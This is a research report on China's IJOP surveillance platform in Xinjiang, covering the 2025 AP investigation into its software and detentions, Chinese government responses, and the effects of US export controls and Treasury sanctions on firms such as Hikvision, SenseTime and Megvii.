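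In September 2025, the Associated Press, a US news agency, published a more detailed account of the central system, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). It uses leaked emails, a leaked copy of the software, and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang. Kang reports that the software behind the IJOP came from Landasoft, a Shanghai company that had once sold i2, an IBM program for analysing police data. A Landasoft manager wrote in an email, "The platform is developed based on i2". IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police.

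This seems slightly inconsistent with the procurement notices, which name a CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier. Perhaps CETC built the platform and Landasoft provided the part that analysed data and produced alerts, but Kang does not explain how the two companies' work fitted together.

Kang explains more clearly what the software did and what people did. The software combined police data into a file on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned the person, worked out a risk score and decided whether to detain them. Scores often started at 100, and people lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or just being Uyghur. The app's person types do not include ethnicity, so an analysis of the app alone could easily have made the system look more neutral than it was.

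Unlike the witnesses of 2018, some of Kang's gave their names. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher, was in a government office in Urumqi in May 2017 when an official clicked a button marked "Push Alert" and the screen filled with names. The official said the police would detain and interrogate these people. Parida Qabylqai, a Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, went to a camp after she came up in the IJOP in February 2018 because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss had thought it was a mistake until he looked her up in the system.

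Sidik and five other former officers and administrators also described arrest quotas, which supports what the official had told Human Rights Watch. (Kang repeats the figure of 24,412 people in one week too, but this almost certainly comes from Bulletin No. 14 and adds nothing to it.)

The software made mistakes. According to leaked emails, Landasoft's engineers rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the system had wrongly classed as high-risk. A former police officer found that cameras often misidentified people. Yet Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, recalled that officers were told "computers cannot lie". So officers made the decision to detain, but they were often afraid to contradict the software.

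### Whether the IJOP still runs

Nobody has published proof that the IJOP is still running in 2026 or that the authorities have shut it down. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study of data centres for the Washington research group C4ADS, describes the platform in the present tense but gives no new evidence that it is still running. The study's newer documents concern other systems. In October 2024, for example, a vocational school in Yanqi county ordered 15 Hikvision face-recognition devices that raise an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew, but a school can run such a system without the IJOP.

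In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) looked at government purchasing more widely and found that Chinese police were still acquiring biometric equipment that uses AI. The Xinjiang data consist of 112,077 records from September 2020 to April 2025 (Tatlow and Feng 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). C4ADS searched for contracts with at least two of 165 surveillance terms. It found 368 in Xinjiang, and the police were the buyer in 55 of them (Introvigne 2026, *The Paper Trail of Repression*). C4ADS warns that the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts, so a lack of recent IJOP contracts would not show that the system had ended.

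New leaks may also be less likely now. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) says that access to archives and fieldwork in China has dwindled, and that data security laws treat routine research as potential espionage.

If the platform still runs, its use has probably changed. Kondi writes that the government wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards forced labour. By then, Human Rights Watch had already found officials using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable people for "labour transfer" to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 also shows CETC building an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims. The contract was worth about 281 million yuan ($43 million). How the police there use the system is unclear.

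### China's answer

The Chinese government set out its general case in March 2019, before the app report appeared, so it could not respond to anything found in the app. In *新疆的反恐、去极端化斗争与人权保障* (2019), a State Council Information Office white paper on counter-terrorism and human rights in Xinjiang, the government argued that separatists, religious extremists and terrorists had carried out frequent attacks, and that curbing them through firm and lawful measures had protected people's rights to life and development.

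Chinese officials called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", and the embassy in London sent the Guardian, one of ICIJ's partners, a statement that ICIJ quotes at length. The embassy denied that any detention camps or orders for them existed. It said the centres taught Mandarin, law and job skills to prevent terrorism, and that trainees could go home regularly. It also said that thousands of terrorist incidents had taken place between the 1990s and 2016 but none in the three years since, and that the measures had nothing to do with religion.

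Some of this has a factual basis. Rioters killed nearly 200 people in Urumqi in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several cities from 2013. The absence of attacks after 2016, if true, is also what one would expect if the campaign had worked. But it wouldn't show that detaining people like Ms. T helped prevent attacks. The claim that trainees could come and go conflicts with former detainees' accounts and with the leaked manual's orders to double-lock dormitory doors and prevent escapes.

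The embassy rejected the documents as a whole without discussing anything specific in them. It did not mention the IJOP, the 24,412 names or the order to detain people when officials could not rule out suspicion. It also did not give a different figure for how many people officials had sent to the centres because of an alert. Zhu Hailun did not respond to ICIJ's questions, and Landasoft did not answer questions from Kang.

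In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang based on documents and interviews with 40 people. The office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch was still using that term for the repression, without qualification. The UN office treated the IJOP as one part of a wider surveillance system, and had no access to the central system either. China formally replied with a document of more than 100 pages, in which the Xinjiang government again made the case for counter-terrorism and vocational training. Chinese diplomats in Geneva dismissed the assessment as the product of disinformation and a presumption of guilt.

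The Xinjiang government came closer to addressing the IJOP in its 2025 statement to the Associated Press. It said that it uses surveillance technology to prevent terrorism and crime, respects privacy, and does not target any ethnic group, and that Western countries use such technology too. Western countries do use it, but the claim about ethnicity is hard to believe. In Bulletin No. 20, the Command reported that it had screened almost 1.9 million Zapya users and noted in brackets that they were Uyghurs.

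## US sanctions on surveillance companies, and the replies, from 2018 to 2026

In its May 2019 report on the IJOP app, Human Rights Watch asked foreign governments to deny visas to Chen Quanguo and other senior Xinjiang officials and freeze their assets. It also asked for export controls on Chinese companies that enabled abuses, naming CETC first. The United States did much of this within about two and a half years. But the main US announcements do not cite Human Rights Watch, and the companies the United States targeted were often not the ones that evidence linked to the IJOP.

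### The export controls of 2018

The United States first used the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations. Nobody may send them goods or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. Those rules cover nearly everything made in the United States, and some products made elsewhere with American parts or know-how.

HBFEC, which wrote the app, was on the US Entity List before Human Rights Watch had the app decoded. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018) added 44 Chinese organizations on 1 August 2018. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put HBFEC among 17 that it believed were illegally obtaining American products for military use. It also listed four of CETC's research institutes and many of their subsidiaries, some for illegal procurement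 and others because the military might end up with what they bought. The bureau gave no warning because, it said, the companies could have used the time to stock up or set up new names.

None of the reasons related to Xinjiang. The bureau also left out the Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi Company, the CETC subsidiary that supplied the IJOP. The Commerce Department did not add the company until July 2021, with its name spelled slightly differently.

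### The Entity List rule of October 2019

The United States made its first listings over Xinjiang five months after the app report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 9 October 2019 and covered 28 organisations. Twenty were police organisations: the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies: the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition companies Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and two technology companies, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin.

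The bureau accused the police bodies of acting against US foreign policy interests and the companies of "enabling" such acts. It said all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not mention the IJOP or the app.

Anyone who wants to send a listed body an item covered by the export rules needs a licence, whether that body is the buyer, a go-between or the final user. The bureau refuses applications by default, but it considers some items case by case, mostly equipment for detecting explosives, radiation, or chemical and biological agents, along with protective gear and some medical products. An American company might therefore get a licence to sell the Kashgar police a bomb detector, but it probably wouldn't get one for a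 server.

The rule does not stop Americans from buying the companies' products, or stop the companies from selling to the police in Xinjiang. Lau (2021), in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*, describes the listing as an import ban and says the bureau claimed that Chinese police used SenseTime's DeepID software against Uyghurs, but the rule contains neither the ban nor the claim.

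The rule also contains no evidence against any particular company. A committee from several US government departments decides who goes on the list. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", and it doesn't have to publish those facts. It can add an organization by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. The only details the rule gives about each company are its addresses, which include locations in Xinjiang for Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin, but not for Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu or iFlytek. An office in Urumqi proves very little, but it suggests that the company had staff in the region.

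The listings match the evidence about the IJOP poorly:

| Company | Known link to the IJOP in 2019 | Position under the 2018 and 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| HBFEC | Wrote the app | Listed in 2018, on military grounds |
| CETC | Its subsidiary supplied the platform | Four research institutes listed in 2018, on military grounds |
| Hikvision | Won a 2017 contract to supply equipment for it | Listed in 2019, over Xinjiang |
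| Baidu | The app used its maps to plan officers' routes | Not listed |
| Megvii | None, after Human Rights Watch corrected its report | Listed in 2019, over Xinjiang |
| SenseTime | None; the report does not name it | Listed in 2019, over Xinjiang |

The listings of Megvii and SenseTime could still be right. The bureau's charge was about high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang generally, and the bureau may have had evidence that it didn't publish. But being on the October 2019 list doesn't show that a company supplied the IJOP.

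Megvii, SenseTime and Hikvision all objected. Megvii said only about 1 percent of its revenue had come from Xinjiang in 2018, and none in the first half of 2019. SenseTime said it was "deeply disappointed" and was writing a code of ethics. Lau reports that SenseTime had sold a 51 percent stake in a Xinjiang surveillance business six months before the listing. Hikvision pointed out that it had already hired a former US diplomat to advise it on human rights.

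The listing of the police also affected American suppliers. Human Rights Watch had reported that the US company Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied some of the DNA sequencers the Xinjiang police bought while building up their capacity to process residents' samples. Thermo Fisher had already promised in February 2019 to stop such sales in Xinjiang. The listing put the same limit on its competitors, at least for products under US export rules.

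### The sanctions on Xinjiang's police and leaders

In July 2020 the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* announced sanctions on the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and four current or former officials: Chen Quanguo; Zhu Hailun, whose signature is on the China Cables; and two heads of the regional police, Huo Liujun and Wang Mingshan. The Global Magnitsky Act lets the US government punish foreigners for serious human rights abuse or corruption anywhere in the world. The sanctions freeze any property the bureau and the officials have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. The State Department also barred Chen, Zhu, Wang and their immediate families from entering the country.

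Human Rights Watch had asked for almost exactly this 14 months earlier. But 17 members of Congress had called for Magnitsky sanctions on Chen in August 2018, so the report probably strengthened a case that others were already making.

On 31 July the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that has 14 divisions and runs much of the region's economy. Chen was its First Political Commissar.

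Unlike the Commerce Department, the Treasury discussed the IJOP at length. It described a system "assisted" by AI that tracked Uyghurs' movements, contacts and reading and then worked out who might be a threat. It added that "according to reports" the authorities sent some of these people to camps. That last point fits the evidence well, and fits Bulletin No. 14 very well. Other parts are shakier:

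- The Treasury stated that the IJOP "created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs". The app could compare faces, but Human Rights Watch had not been able to confirm that the platform had access to DNA or voice samples.
- It stated that the police used the IJOP to watch what people read. Officials did note down some people's books on home visits, but the app's book search was apparently unused.
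- Citing press reports, it stated that the IJOP "looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance". The app's code contradicts this, since most of its alerts have nothing to do with how a person looks.

The Treasury's last claim seems to confuse the IJOP with the facial recognition cameras described in a New York Times article from April 2019, which has very similar wording. Many of those cameras were in cities far from Xinjiang. The authorities did use the IJOP against Uyghurs as a group, as with the Zapya users, but they did so through phone records and lists. A reader who relied on the Treasury's description would think the IJOP was a camera that recognises Uyghurs, and would miss most of what made it dangerous.

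The Treasury did not correct the passage. It used it again, almost word for word, in December 2021.

### SenseTime's share sale

The US Treasury published *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse on International Human Rights Day* on 10 December 2021. It imposed Magnitsky sanctions on two heads of Xinjiang's regional government, Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz. It also added SenseTime to the NS-CMIC List of Chinese companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not invest in.

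The Treasury can put a company on this list for owning a business that works, or has worked, in China's surveillance technology sector, without showing that the company took part in any abuse. It named a wholly owned SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen that had developed software to determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". In patent applications, the subsidiary had advertised that it could recognise Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

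A patent application is good evidence of what a company wanted to sell, and this one is damning because it's hard to think of an innocent reason to build such a product. But it doesn't show that police in Xinjiang used the software. In the same announcement, the Treasury describes the IJOP in its case against the two officials but doesn't connect SenseTime to the platform.

The Treasury made its announcement on the day SenseTime was due to set the price of its shares for a Hong Kong listing, which it had been working towards since 2019. Two founders who had met at the Chinese University of Hong Kong set up the company in 2014, and by 2020 its yearly sales had reached $530 million.

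SenseTime replied the next day in its *Company Statement* (2021). It called the accusations "unfounded" and a "fundamental misperception", and regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". It pointed to its ethics council, which includes outside experts, and said it had complied with the law in all material respects. The statement did not mention the patents, the Uyghurs or Xinjiang.

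On Monday 13 December 2021, SenseTime postponed the share sale and promised to refund everyone who had already paid. It had hoped to raise up to $767 million. According to The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021), the company had earlier planned to raise $2 billion, so it had cut its target by more than half before the Treasury acted.

A week later SenseTime restarted its IPO on the same terms but with different buyers. Lung and Li (2021), in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*, report that nine large investors had agreed in advance to buy about two-thirds of the shares. They included a state-backed fund for reforming state enterprises, several Shanghai investment bodies and the carmaker SAIC. SenseTime excluded US investors from the offering. Two of the banks handling the sale dropped out, but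 HSBC stayed.

SenseTime also maintained that the sanctions did not stop Americans from buying its shares. Its argument was probably that the Treasury had listed SenseTime Group Limited, while SenseTime Group Inc. was selling the shares. SenseTime evidently didn't want to test this argument during the sale.

SenseTime's shares began trading on 30 December, 13 days later than first planned. The company raised about $740 million by selling 1.5 billion shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of its price range. That price valued it at $16.4 billion, according to Murdoch and Wu (2021). Bloomberg's *SenseTime Jumps on Debut After IPO Delayed by U.S. Sanctions* reported that the shares rose by as much as 23 percent during the day and closed at HK$4.13, up 7.3 percent. Kenny Ng, an analyst at Everbright Sun Hung Kai, told Murdoch and Wu that investors had already taken the sanctions into account and that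 the low price had left room for the shares to rise.

The Treasury's sanctions delayed SenseTime's share sale by about two weeks and reduced the proceeds by at most $27 million. The sanctions may not account for all of that shortfall, because the company might have had to accept the lowest price anyway. The bigger change was in who invested, as investors tied to the Chinese state took much of the place that foreign funds might have had. These investors seem less likely than an American pension fund to ask what the company sells to the police.

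The sale protected shareholders only until June 2022, when early investors were first free to sell and the shares lost almost half their value in one day.

### What the sanctions changed

The Commerce Department doesn't publish its decisions on individual licence applications, so it is hard to measure how much American technology the listings kept from these companies. Revenue is easier to track, but many other things affect it. Hikvision's revenue rose from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024. Its profit fell from 16.8 billion yuan in 2021 to about 12 billion in 2024, but spending by Chinese local governments, which are important customers, also fell. SenseTime's revenue was about 3.4 billion yuan in 2020, peaked in 2021, and was about 3.8 billion in 2024.

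These figures show that the Entity List did not cripple the companies, but they cannot show how fast the companies would have grown without it. Other measures probably affected Hikvision's US sales more. Congress passed a law in August 2018 barring federal agencies from buying its cameras, and the US communications regulator stopped approving its new models in November 2022. The US government cited national security for both measures.

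Megvii may have been hurt more. It had applied for a Hong Kong listing in 2019, and Lau reports that it described its ties to Xinjiang as "minimal" in a 600-page document it gave the exchange. Local investors and activists petitioned the exchange to refuse the listing. Megvii gave up after the Entity List rule and applied in Shanghai instead in March 2021. Bruce Pang, an analyst at China Renaissance Securities, told Lau he expected Washington to add more Chinese AI companies to its investment blacklist. Three days after her article appeared, the Treasury added Megvii, Yitu, Meiya Pico and five others.

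The best evidence that pressure changed a company's behaviour comes from Hikvision. In March 2023 the Commerce Department added five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries, set up to carry out the five police contracts of 2017, to the Entity List. In December 2024 Hikvision disclosed that it had ended those contracts. By then it had faced export controls, investment bans, lost customers and questions from investors such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund, so the decision cannot be attributed to any one measure. The cameras may still be in place, and if another company now maintains them, people in Moyu county may not have noticed any difference.

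In May 2020 the Commerce Department added nine more Chinese bodies to the list over Xinjiang, including a forensic science institute run by the Ministry of Public Security. It removed the institute in November 2023 in return for China's help against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Nobody claimed that the institute had changed its conduct. Human rights listings can evidently be traded for other concessions, which gives listed companies more reason to wait instead of reforming.

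New listings continued until at least December 2024, when the Commerce Department added the camera maker Uniview, partly over surveillance of Uyghurs. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had accused Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker BYD of supporting the Chinese military. Baidu is one of the four companies Human Rights Watch named in its 2019 recommendations, but the Pentagon's accusation concerned the military. In a student report from the Jackson School of Global Affairs, Cota, Elkins and colleagues (2026) criticized "coverage problems" and "systemic failures" in the existing rules.

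Export controls work on things that a buyer can't easily get elsewhere, but the IJOP mostly needs databases, phones and many officials, and China has plenty of all three. Controls might have done more when the police were still building their systems with American software and equipment.

### China's reply to the sanctions

After the October 2019 listings, China's Foreign Ministry denied that Xinjiang had the human rights problems Washington described and accused it of looking for an excuse to interfere. The Commerce Ministry demanded that the United States take the companies off the list. Neither ministry discussed what each company had sold to the police. In its official reply to the December 2021 sanctions, quoted by The China Project, China accused the United States of a "sinister intention of using Xinjiang to contain China".

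Beijing's suspicion of US motives has some basis. The 2018 listings were openly about China's military, the 2019 ones came during a trade war, and Washington later gave up a listing as part of a deal. But mixed motives don't make the US wrong about the abuses, and Beijing's complaint does not rebut the evidence in the police's own bulletins.

China began imposing its own sanctions in 2020. Four days after the Treasury sanctioned Chen, Beijing sanctioned senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz, congressman Chris Smith, US religious freedom ambassador Sam Brownback, and a congressional commission on China. In March 2021, after the European Union sanctioned Zhu Hailun and other Xinjiang officials, China sanctioned ten Europeans and four organisations. The ten included Adrian Zenz, who had helped authenticate the China Cables. In December 2021 China sanctioned four members of the US Commission on International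 Religious Freedom, including Nury Turkel, a Uyghur lawyer.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China's legislature passed and put into force on 10 June 2021, gave these measures a firmer legal basis. Under it, the government may act against anyone who has helped to draft, decide on or carry out foreign sanctions it considers discriminatory, and against their relatives and organisations they run. It may refuse them visas, freeze their assets and forbid business with them. The law also forbids anyone to carry out such sanctions, and lets Chinese people and companies sue those who do for damages. An international company can therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law. Hong Kong was a partial exception, because in August 2021 Beijing postponed a plan to extend the law there. SenseTime could therefore exclude American investors that December without raising the question of whether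 it was breaking the law.

China has also sanctioned people who collect evidence. In December 2023 it cited the law when it sanctioned Kharon, a US research company that traces supply chains in Xinjiang, and Nicole Morgret, who had worked for C4ADS. It had already sanctioned Human Rights Watch in December 2019 and its director, Kenneth Roth, in August 2020. Beijing gave Hong Kong as the reason for both of these earlier sanctions and did not mention the app.
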